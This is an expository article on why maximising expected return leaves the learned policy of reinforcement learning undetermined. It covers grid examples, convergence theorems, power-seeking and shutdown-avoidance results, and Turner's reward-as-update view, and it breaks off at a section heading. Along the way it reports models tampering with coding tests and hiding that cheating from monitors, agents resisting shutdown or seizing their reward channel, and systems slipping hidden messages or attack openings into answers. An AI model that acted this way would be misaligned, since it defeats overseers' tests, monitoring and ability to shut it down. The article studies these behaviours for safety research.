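# Why maximising expected return does not determine which policy reinforcement learning produces

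## What expected return measures and what it leaves undetermined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated factory or a conversation, and receives numbers that rate the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions followed by higher numbers become more likely. Engineers have long used this method for robots and game-playing programs, and developers of large language models now use it to train their models to follow instructions and work through long problems.

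Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as a search for the behaviour with the highest average total reward. Many different behaviours can have the same average total, so working out what would maximise reward may not be enough to predict what a trained system will do. Researchers still disagree about how much this total leaves undetermined in practice, and about what determines the rest. The answer matters most for predicting how a system will act in situations that its training never contained.

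### The formal setting

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state from a set S, and the learning system takes an action from a set A. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. A reward function R assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next word or word fragment. The reward may come only at the end, when a checker marks the final answer right or wrong.

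The usual convention counts later rewards for less. A discount factor γ, a number below one, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, and the sum of the discounted rewards in a single run is the return of that run. Since chance enters both the environment and the policy, one policy can have different returns on different runs. Training therefore aims at the average over chance, the expected return. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as J(π), with sₜ and aₜ for the state and action at step t:

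J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy is one with the highest J. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it never randomises, but the definition allows many optimal policies.

A grid of nine cells makes this concrete.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 (vase) | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 (goal) |

A robot starts in cell 1 and can move up, down, left or right; a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Moving into cell 9 gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and nothing else earns a reward. A vase stands on cell 5 and breaks if the robot drives over it.

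With γ = 0.9, a robot on a shortest route collects its reward on the fourth move, after three steps of delay, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour of two extra moves lowers the return to 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so discounting favours the shortest routes. All six shortest routes have the same return of 0.729: 1-2-3-6-9, 1-2-5-6-9, 1-2-5-8-9, 1-4-5-6-9, 1-4-5-8-9 and 1-4-7-8-9. Four of them cross cell 5 and break the vase, but this doesn't change the return because R has no entry for vases. Policies like these are return-equivalent, meaning that they have the same or nearly the same expected return in the situations that training contains.

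### Return as a linear function of occupancy

To see how much room return leaves in general, it helps to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure η of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

For the route 1-2-3-6-9, the entries are 1 for "right in cell 1", 0.9 for "right in cell 2", 0.81 for "down in cell 3" and 0.729 for "down in cell 6". The formalism then keeps the robot in cell 9 forever at zero reward, which adds the remaining 6.561 and brings the total to 10. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the entries sum to 1/(1−γ) for every policy. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) multiply the entries by 1−γ, which turns them into probabilities. If the run stopped after each step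 with probability 1−γ, each rescaled entry would be the probability that it ended with that action in that state.

Return follows from η in one line. Multiply each entry by the reward for that state and action, and add up:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

This is an inner product. In the grid, R has only two nonzero entries, "down in cell 6" and "right in cell 8", and both are 1. The return is therefore η(6, down) + η(8, right), which does not include the other 34 entries of the occupancy measure.

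Those entries are not entirely free to vary. The discounted frequency with which the robot acts in a cell must equal the probability that it starts there plus γ times the discounted frequency with which it arrives there. This gives one equation per state, so the |S|·|A| entries have |S|(|A|−1) free dimensions, provided that some policy reaches every state. With ten states and four actions, there are 30. The grid has 27, three of which concern the choice of action in cell 9, where every action has the same effect. Fixing the expected return removes only one dimension.

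The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and Karwowski and colleagues show that each of its corners is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. A companion blog post, also titled *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the reward as a direction through this solid. Return rises along that direction and is constant on each slice perpendicular to it. Maximising return is therefore a linear program, and the points furthest in the rewarded direction form a face of the polytope.

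The size of that face depends on the reward. If someone drew every entry of R at random, the face would almost always be a single corner, so only one occupancy measure would be optimal. This is seldom true of the rewards that people actually write, with a 1 for success and zeros elsewhere. In the grid, the optimal face has six corners, one for each shortest route. Leaving cell 9 aside, it has four dimensions, one for each of the cells 1, 2, 4 and 5, where two moves are equally good. Across this face, the occupancy of the vase's cell ranges from 0 to 0.81 while the return stays at 0.729.

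This geometry describes the objective, not how training optimises it. A commenter on the blog post remarks that reinforcement learning on language models probably does not much resemble a direct climb through the polytope. That seems right, and it limits what the geometry can contribute to a theory of training. The indeterminacy remains, because it depends only on J being linear in η. Milosevic and Scherf point out that objectives such as exploration and diversity are often not linear in η, and developers can add such terms to distinguish between policies that have equal expected return under the original reward.

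### Optimal from the start and optimal everywhere

The literature uses "optimal" in two senses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a policy optimal if it maximises expected return from the states in which runs begin. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses a stricter sense, in which an optimal policy chooses only actions of the highest value in every state, including states it never enters. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally from then on.

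In the grid, far more policies are optimal from the start than are optimal everywhere. Each route visits five cells and fixes the action in four of them, since there is nothing left to decide in cell 9. The other four cells each allow four actions, so 4⁴ = 256 deterministic policies follow the same route and differ only in cells the robot never reaches. With six routes, 1,536 deterministic policies are optimal from the start. Only 16 are optimal everywhere, because cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 each have two optimal actions and the rest have one. The remaining 1,520 would waste moves or never reach the goal if someone placed the robot in certain cells off its route, where it might, for example, drive into a wall for ever. This does not lower their expected return from the start.

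The grid has 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies (ignoring cell 9), and requiring maximal return still excludes more than 97 per cent of them.

A result proved for one sense of "optimal" may not hold for the other. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), the optimal policies are exactly the mixtures of the deterministic optimal ones. This is true of policies that are optimal in every state, but it can fail for policies that are optimal only from the start. For example, one policy might follow 1-2-3-6-9, while another follows 1-4-7-8-9 but would drive into the wall if it were ever in cell 2. If the two are averaged cell by cell, the robot will sometimes enter cell 2 and waste time against the wall.

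Counting the optimal policies also doesn't give the probability that training will produce one that breaks the vase, because expected return assigns no weights to policies it ranks equal. Two thirds of the policies that are optimal from the start state break the vase, as do half of the 16 that are optimal in every state.

### Four sources of indeterminacy

The six routes are an example of exact ties, in which policies behave differently on the training task but earn the same return. Xu argues that such ties are common when developers train language models to reason. A mathematical problem usually has several valid derivations, and a reward that depends only on the final answer is the same for all of them. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut and then writes a plausible but false justification also earns that reward. As in the vase example, the reward leaves out something that matters,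 in this case the quality of the reasoning. Xu's argument is mainly theoretical, and a small penalty on length or format already breaks some of the ties. Where ties exist, even a tiny change in the reward can shift the optimum to a quite different policy, but only a very detailed reward would break all of them.

Even when the reward favours one policy, training may never reach it if another policy is almost as good. Suppose the reward is 1.001 for entering the goal from cell 6 and 1 for entering from cell 8. In cell 5, "right" is now better than "down" by 0.0009. Under the natural policy gradient, a standard training algorithm, every update multiplies the odds between two actions by e raised to the step size times the difference in their values. With a step size of 1, and with the rest of the policy already optimal, it takes about 5,100 updates to lower the odds of choosing "down" over "right"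 from even to one in a hundred. The same reduction takes about 27 updates for "up", which is worse by 0.17 because it takes two extra moves. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) shows that, in general, the speed at which this algorithm's policy approaches its limit close to the end of training depends exponentially on the gap between the best actions and the next best. This analysis assumes exact values, but real training estimates them from a limited number of noisy runs, where noise easily hides a difference of a thousandth.

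Expected return also leaves the policy undetermined in states that training did not visit. An occupancy measure determines the policy in every state where its total is positive, since the probability of an action is that action's share of the state's total. Where the total is zero, the share is undefined, so Karwowski and colleagues allow the policy to be anything there. The 256 policies that produce each route differ only in what they do in such states. Situations that never or almost never occurred in training are out of distribution.

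A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so what it learned in cells 1, 2, 3 and 6 also affects what it does in cell 7. An inductive bias is a tendency of a learning process to arrive at some solutions rather than others that score equally well. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, attributes such biases to the optimiser, the network's architecture, the order of the training data and several other design choices. It claims that these biases, rather than the score on the training data, govern how a model acts on unfamiliar input. This is true for states with no occupancy, but only partly true for states that training visited rarely, because the reward received there still has some influence. The states the policy visited early on, while it was still exploring, also affect what it learns, as do those on its final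 route.

Even two policies that choose the same action in every state may compute those actions differently. One network may in effect compute "go right until the wall, then down", while another stores a separate action for each of the nine cells. Their behaviour on the three-by-three grid would not distinguish them. On a four-by-four grid with the goal in the new corner, the first network would still reach the goal, but the second would have no stored action for the added cells.

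Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tried to isolate this case. They distinguish it from ordinary multiple optima, which usually visit different states or take different actions. They computed an optimal policy for a task, recorded its action in every state, and trained several networks to imitate the record, each from a different random initialisation. They then used a model checker, software that computes every possible course of events and its probability, to identify networks that behaved identically. When they measured how strongly each input feature affected each network's output, they found that identically behaving networks ranked the features differently. Groups of such networks acting jointly also withstood changes to the environment better than single networks did, which suggests that the internal differences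 can affect behaviour. The networks learned by imitation in small, fully specified environments, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in a system trained by reinforcement. Measuring feature importance is also a fairly crude way to compare computations.

More training can help distinguish between policies with nearly equal expected return, and broader training can help with unvisited states. Neither helps when the expected returns are exactly equal. Internal differences between policies are even harder to address, because no amount of observation in the original environment reveals them.

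### What convergence and regret guarantees cover

Reinforcement learning has many theorems proving that a particular algorithm finds the optimum. Nearly all of them concern value, the expected return from a given state. The optimal value is unique even when several policies achieve it, as Skalse and colleagues note, so these theorems don't establish which of those policies an algorithm will produce.

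Policy mirror descent is a family of methods in which each update shifts probability towards actions of higher value, while a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. The methods differ in their choice of penalty, and the natural policy gradient is one of them. Milosevic and Scherf argue that the algorithms most used in practice, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), can also be understood as mirror descent. The classical guarantee for the family is that after k updates, the policy's value in every state falls short of the optimal value by at most a constant divided by k+1. This guarantee does not imply that the policy itself converges.

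Li and Wei prove that for a broad class of penalties, those derived from a function that treats each action's probability separately, the policy converges to one particular optimal policy even when several actions are equally good. The theorem does not identify that policy, but for the natural policy gradient the update rule gives part of the answer. Two actions whose values are equal throughout training receive the same multiplier at every step, so the initial policy, not the reward, determines the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that starts by favouring one of them nine to one will still do so at the end.

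For other penalties the policy may never settle. A follow-up paper by the same two researchers, *Does Policy Mirror Descent Converge in Policy with Non-Decomposable Mirror Maps?* (Li and Wei, 2026), gives a counterexample with one state and three actions, whose rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Li and Wei found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The probability of the zero-reward action shrinks towards zero and the value climbs to its maximum, as guaranteed. But the split between the other two actions oscillates forever, more and more slowly, with the share of each ranging between roughly 38 and 62 per cent. The penalty is contrived (it contains the sine of a logarithm of a logarithm), and no one would train a system with it. Still, the example proves that the value can converge to its maximum while the policy keeps shifting between equally good actions.

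Guarantees about regret have the same limitation. Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's expected return, so return-equivalent policies have equal or nearly equal regret by definition. A small bound on average regret also doesn't determine what kind of errors remain. In the grid, for example, a bound of 0.001 allows two very different errors. If entering from cell 6 gives a reward of 1.001, a policy that always enters from cell 8 has a regret of about 0.0007, which is negligible. If one run in a thousand begins in cell 3, a policy whose usual route avoids that cell, but which drives into the wall for ever when placed there, has a regret of 0.0009. Both policies satisfy the bound, but the second fails completely whenever it starts in cell 3. AISI makes this point about training that continues during deployment. Such training keeps the training situations close to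 the real ones, but it provides only an average-case bound, so single errors can still occur. That bound gives little assurance where a single error could do great harm.

### Prediction and explanation

Expected return supports some predictions well. If training on the grid has succeeded, the robot will reach the goal in four moves, because every optimal policy does. A prediction is safe if it holds for all the return-equivalent policies. Expected return therefore can't safely predict whether the vase will stay intact or what will happen when someone moves the starting point to cell 7.

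Often this is harmless, since one correct solution is as good as another. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes an exception, which the institute calls the exploitable search problem. Tasks such as writing code or giving research advice have many correct solutions, and if the reward accepts all of them, a system with aims of its own could repeatedly choose ones that also do damage. It might pick a program that works but leaves an opening for a later attack, or wording that carries a hidden message. The reward would not penalise any single answer, and the harm would lie in the pattern of choices among answers that score alike. The existence of these free choices does not show whether training produces systems with such aims.

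Explanations given after the event have the same problem. Suppose the trained robot follows 1-2-5-6-9 and breaks the vase, and someone explains that it does so because this behaviour was rewarded. That is true, but it would have been equally true if the robot had followed 1-2-3-6-9 and left the vase intact. The reward explains only what the return-equivalent policies have in common, here the four moves, so something else has to explain why the robot learned one policy rather than another. AISI has a similar complaint about most current explanations of how language models fail out of distribution. It says they amount to "post-hoc stories" about a model that relied on a brittle shortcut, whereas a proper theory would have predicted the failure beforehand.

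An observer also cannot work out the reward function from the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues study programs that try to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and show that many reward functions fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. For example, one could add a small reward for each move towards cell 9 and subtract some for each move away. If we give each cell a number, and each adjustment equals the new cell's discounted number minus the old cell's number, the optimal policies don't change. Someone who watched the robot take its shortest route a million times would still not know which of the two reward functions it had learned from.

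## The view that the reward function predicts the policy

Many researchers assume that observers can usually predict behaviour from the reward function, even if they cannot do the reverse. On this view, if training has gone well, the trained agent (a system that chooses actions) behaves much like an optimal policy for its reward, so anyone who knows the reward function and the environment can work out roughly what the agent will do without examining the network.

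The writing of reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton reflects this view. In a 2025 passage that Xu quotes, they complain that language models typically learn from people's judgements of their answers, which leaves the models "not directly grounded in the reality of the world". Rewards based on real consequences would fix this only to the extent that reward determines what a system learns. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne defend a closely related view, that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in the process that supplies its reward. An agent that plans for reward would be expected to do this, but researchers dispute whether current models plan for reward.

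### How training narrows the field

Training can narrow the set of possible policies considerably. In the grid, only 1,602 deterministic policies bring the robot from cell 1 to the goal, and all but 66 of them take a shortest route. If each training run starts in a random cell, maximising expected return leaves only the 16 policies that are optimal from every cell. All 16 take the same action in cell 7, an action that training from cell 1 alone does not determine.

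Training on many different tasks can have the same effect on a larger scale. A habit that doesn't lower the reward in one task may lower it in another, and further optimisation then tends to remove the habit. But half of those 16 policies still break the vase, because variety helps only where it makes a property affect the reward.

The view is also good at predicting what would happen under a different reward. If someone moves the reward from cell 9 to cell 3 and successfully trains a new robot, the new robot will go to cell 3. A list of the first robot's habits would not have predicted this.

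### Power-seeking among optimal policies

Some predictions don't even require knowing the reward function, because they hold for the optimal policies of most reward functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from an environment with no reward function and ask which actions would be optimal under most possible reward functions.

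Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The first leads to a single end state, W. The second leads to a hallway, from which the agent can go on to X, Y or Z. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. Each state has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor approaching one, so rewards received before the end state don't matter.

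An optimal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so the agent takes the second door with probability 3/4. With k end states behind the second door, the probability is k/(k+1). This result depends on the discount factor. If it were zero, the agent would compare W only with the hallway and would take each door with probability 1/2.

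The general theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. In six of these, W has the 4, so the first door is optimal. In each of those six, swapping W's reward with that of X, Y or Z makes the second door optimal. The 18 resulting assignments are all different, so the second door is optimal in three times as many assignments as the first.

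Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Their theorem applies when some swap of states fits one set of long-run outcomes inside a larger set. Under some further conditions on how the sets overlap, at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

To connect this with power, they define the power of a state as the optimal value an agent can get from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the state itself and rescale the rest to an amount per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of W is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the hallway is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The second door therefore leads to more power. (That 3/4 is specific to the uniform distribution, whereas the probability of 3/4 holds for any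 continuous one.)

Seeking power is not by definition optimal, however. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because going to the higher-power state is a detour for most reward functions.

The application that has drawn the most attention is shutdown. If an environment represents shutdown as an end state that the agent can't leave, and the agent could otherwise settle in many other states, then for most reward functions an agent that maximises long-run average reward avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, optimal play tends to avoid an adjacent ghost, even though most reward functions don't resemble the game's score.

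"Most" here refers to a count of reward functions, but people don't choose reward functions at random. An engineer who puts a reward of 1 on W and 0 elsewhere gets an agent that always takes the first door. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely to occur than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. In their example of a robot in a room with a vase, breaking the vase rules out every future in which it is intact, so the theory suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. But the grid's reward function is an exception, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

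### Agents that fall short of the optimum

These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

The argument largely holds for policies that fall slightly short of optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's dissertation, contains a theorem that extends the power-seeking result from optimal policies to policies within ε of optimal. The two doors, with uniform rewards, show why this is plausible. The power of the hallway exceeds that of W by 1/4, so an agent that loses less than 1/4 per step through poor choices can still achieve more from the hallway.

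Large shortfalls can reverse the comparison. In another example from Turner and colleagues, an agent that explores at random must choose between two states. The first leads to two end states, which the agent easily finds. The second leads to three, but two of these can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomical number, so the agent will almost certainly never find them. The second state offers more power in theory, but the agent can achieve more from the first in practice, because only the options that training discovers are relevant.

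*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its result covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a parameter leads it to choose the first set, some rearrangement of that parameter leads it to choose the second. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters lead to the second set as to the first. This strengthens the earlier majority to a multiple, such as the three-to-one ratio in the two-door example.

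The main illustration again comes from Pac-Man. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, a cherry and an apple. Death has the highest utility in only two of them, so a maximiser eats a fruit in the other four. A minimiser also eats a fruit in four of the six, because death has the lowest utility in only two. A procedure that picks an outcome at random ends up with a fruit two times out of three. A procedure that heads for the ghost regardless of its parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

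The greater generality weakens the link to reward maximisation. If maximisers and minimisers both avoid the ghost, avoiding it is no evidence that an agent maximises its reward. The theorem depends instead on how the training process responds when someone rearranges the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli concede that they cannot explicitly evaluate this for reinforcement learning's training procedures. They reason from examples in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and speculate that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget. The speculation is reasonable, because a method that produced the same robot wherever the reward was placed would be of little use. But a method can be useful if it responds only to the rewards people want to set, while the theorem also needs it to respond to rearrangements that nobody would choose, including rewards on states that exploration never reaches.

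Turner had by then come to doubt that the results apply directly to trained networks. He reasoned, in a footnote to his paper with Tadepalli, that reward changes how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward outside training.

### Goals that agree with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the result to trained agents despite this doubt. They assume that the agent learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training is optimal, which need not be the training reward. They call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set.

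In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, reward functions for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level are both consistent with training. An agent whose goal is to reach the end will run past a coin placed elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

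The argument about shutdown then has four steps.

1. Rewards on states that never occurred in training have no effect on what was optimal there. Rearranging those rewards therefore never takes a reward function out of the set.
2. The agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. It would visit the shutdown state once. If it carries on, it can reach states to which it can return again and again. Let V be the expected number of visits to one of these, counting later visits for less.
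3. Suppose shutdown is optimal. Then its reward is at least V times the reward of the other state. If V is greater than one, shutdown must have the higher reward of the two. Swapping the two rewards makes carrying on better, because the agent now collects the higher reward V times over.
4. If n states have a V greater than one, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favour carrying on. At least n/(n+1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

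With a discount factor of 0.9, a state the agent can stay in has a V greater than one if the agent can reach it within 22 moves. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 459 moves, so more states qualify. If 99 states qualify, at least 99 per cent of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

The percentage describes trained agents only if training picks a goal from the set at random. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. They also assume that no training state is reachable from the new situation and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters a good deal because if every available state had a negative reward, an agent could do best by shutting down at once.

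The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to accept, because a learning process with an inductive bias favours some compatible goals over others. A modest bias could outweigh a ratio of 99 to one. If training favoured each goal that accepts shutdown by a factor of 99 over each goal that resists it, the two groups would be equally likely. The proof also departs from the strong form of the view, which implies that the agent is optimal for the reward it received in training. Krakovna and Kramar's agent is optimal for *some* reward function that agrees with its training, and they need a further assumption to say which.

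### When a small change in reward moves the policy

The reward function has limited power to predict the policy, even for an agent that is optimal for its training reward. Real reward functions are approximate, so a useful prediction should still hold when the reward function is slightly wrong. Xu examines whether it does by treating the optimal policy as a function of the reward.

Small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in optimal values. If each reward changes by at most δ, the discounted total along any path changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ), so no optimal value changes by more than that. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.001 in the rewards shifts the optimal values by at most 0.01. An action that was worse than the best by more than twice this bound cannot become optimal.

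The policy itself is stable only where the best action is unique. To show what happens at a tie, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a small amount ε, then uses the Bellman equation to find a reward function that yields the new values. Under this equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The new reward function differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε, but the action with the raised value is now the only optimal one. If a policy had divided its probability evenly among m tied actions, (m−1)/m of that probability moves to the favoured action, however small ε is.

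In a task with a single decision between two actions, each with a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.01 on the first action means that a policy that maximises reward must always choose the second. Its probability of choosing the second action rises from 0 to 1 if it had always chosen the first, and from 0.5 to 1 if it had chosen each half the time.

Entropy regularisation removes the jump. It adds α times the policy's entropy to the objective, where entropy measures how random the policy's choices are and α is called the temperature. The optimal policy is then unique, and the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the action's value divided by α. At a temperature of 0.1, the same penalty raises the probability of the second action only from 0.50 to 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), about 0.525.

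The smoothing weakens as the temperature falls. At 0.01 the preferred action has a probability of 0.73, and at 0.001 it is almost certain. At a high temperature, however, the policy keeps choosing actions that are plainly worse. At 0.1, an action worth 0.1 less than the only alternative still has a probability of 0.27.

Xu proves that a change of δ in the rewards shifts the policy's probabilities in any state by at most δ/(2α(1−γ)). For the single decision, where γ can be zero, the bound is 0.05, twice the actual shift of 0.025. For long tasks the bound becomes very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a temperature α of 0.1, a change of 0.002 raises the bound to 1, which allows the policy to switch completely. The policy no longer jumps as the rewards vary, but it may still change very steeply.

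The regularised optimum is unique, so once the temperature is fixed, the reward function does determine the policy, at least for an agent that reaches the optimum. In the grid, this would determine how often the robot takes each of the six routes. From cell 2, the robot can continue along a shortest route through cell 3 or through cell 5, where the vase is. Cell 5 leaves two good moves and cell 3 only one, so the entropy term favours cell 5. At temperatures close to zero, the odds are 2^0.9 to 1, and the same odds apply to the choice in cell 4. The robot therefore drives over the vase in about 65 per cent of runs.

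The results about values, jumps and smoothing are proofs about optimal policies. Xu also uses them to interpret other researchers' experiments, but they support those interpretations less firmly. In one experiment, OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80 per cent. With a stronger grader that penalised tampering, the models learned not to cheat. This fits the view, because the reward the grader actually gave predicted the models' behaviour better than the designers' intentions did.

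When the researchers also penalised models whose written reasoning revealed an attempt to cheat, some cheating continued, but the reasoning no longer showed it. Xu interprets this as a jump from one policy to another, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. A large change in reward can produce a large change in behaviour without any discontinuity. The penalty of 0.0003 per token that other researchers used to control the length of a model's reasoning can also change the reward substantially, since a response that misses its target by a thousand tokens loses 0.3.

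Another of Xu's cases fits the view less well. Training the language model Qwen2.5-7B to reason by rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent, but the share of its answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. Xu attributes the fall to the lack of any reward for meeting constraints. But such a reward function rewards correct answers equally whether or not they meet the constraints. Unless the constraints made it harder to answer correctly, the reward predicts neither a fall nor a rise, so something else must explain the fall.

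Xu's experiment comes closest to a direct test. He trained a model with 72 billion parameters on three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward model, then trained a second model after slightly modifying the reward model for safety. The two models scored very differently on safety and human-value benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. But Xu doesn't state how large the modification to the reward was, and he compares individual trained models, which, as he notes elsewhere, can differ because of training noise alone.

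## The view that the history of reinforcement shapes the policy

If the reward function doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B became worse at meeting constraints, the explanation may lie in how training updated the network. On this view, a trained policy results from which actions it happened to try, which of them earned reward, and how each update changed the weights. Alex Turner, who also proved the theorems on power-seeking, gave the best-known defence of this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay for an online forum on AI alignment.

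Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network. Turner argues that advanced reinforcement learning generally won't produce such agents, although many researchers expected it to do so more or less by definition.

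### Reward as an update signal

His main example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of these thoughts are about friends, shops and food. If the person had gone because pizza would activate their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetition could produce a reward optimizer. But this would happen most directly in someone who already acts for the sake of reward.

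The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot later works out that the button triggers updates to its network. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, since past updates strengthened computations about rubbish. A robot that aims at clean rooms even has a reason to leave the button alone, because an update in favour of button-pressing would make it a worse cleaner. (Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot might still seize the button to prevent unwanted changes, which would be power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.)

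Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. His revised claim was that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A policy update can create new computations as well as strengthen old ones.

### The simplest policy gradient

Let θ stand for the network's weights, τ for one complete run and G(τ) for its return. The expected return is the sum of P(τ)·G(τ) over all possible runs, and only the probabilities P(τ) depend on θ. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

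∇J = E[ G(τ) · ∇log P(τ) ]

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ:

∇J = E[ G(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates this average from sampled runs. With a single run and a step size α, the update is

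θ ← θ + α · G(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The return affects the update only by scaling the size of the step. The update sums over only the actions that the policy took, so the reward an untried action would have earned has no effect.

This matters even when two actions earn the same return. Suppose that the robot in the grid stores a separate number, called a logit, for each action in each cell, and that an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The gradient of log π(a) is then 1 − π(a) with respect to the logit of a, and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other action b. Suppose the robot already takes only shortest routes, and that in cell 2 it goes right, past the vase, or down, over the vase, with equal probability. Both moves earn the same return, so the expected update is zero, but each actual update depends on the run sampled. If the first run through cell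 2 goes down, then with α = 1 the return of 0.729 raises the logit for "down" by 0.36 and lowers the logit for "right" by the same amount. The robot will now break the vase on about 67 per cent of its runs through cell 2. If the first run had gone right instead, the figure would be about 33 per cent.

History can also keep training away from an action that is clearly better. Take a bandit, a task with a single decision. Action A has probability 0.999 and pays 0.9, while action B has probability 0.001 and pays 1.0. The expected reward is 0.9001, and the expected gradient for B's logit is

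π(B) · (R(B) − J) = 0.001 × 0.0999 ≈ 0.0001

The average update slightly favours B, the better action, but individual updates differ greatly depending on which action is sampled. With α = 1, an episode that samples B raises its logit by 0.999, and an episode that samples A lowers B's logit by 0.0009. If the policy's probabilities stayed fixed, the chance that it would not try B in 100 episodes would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. With updates after every episode, 100 episodes without B lower its probability from 0.001 to about 0.00085, which makes the policy less likely to try B later. The chance that it still hasn't tried B after 10,000 episodes is about 19 per cent, compared with less than 0.01 per cent if the probabilities stayed fixed.

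Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.9, sampling A has no effect, so the decline stops, but the policy still can't learn that B is better without trying it. Even with exact expected gradients, B takes about 5,000 updates to become as likely as A. The natural policy gradient would take 69 because it doesn't scale down its updates for rare actions, but it also needs an estimate of B's reward. The policy after a given amount of training therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

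B is easier to discover than most elaborate strategies. A reward-tampering scheme that requires ten particular moves, each with a probability of 0.01, would occur by chance once in 10²⁰ runs. Turner's case against reward-seeking relies partly on such improbability.

### Selection for everything that accompanies reward

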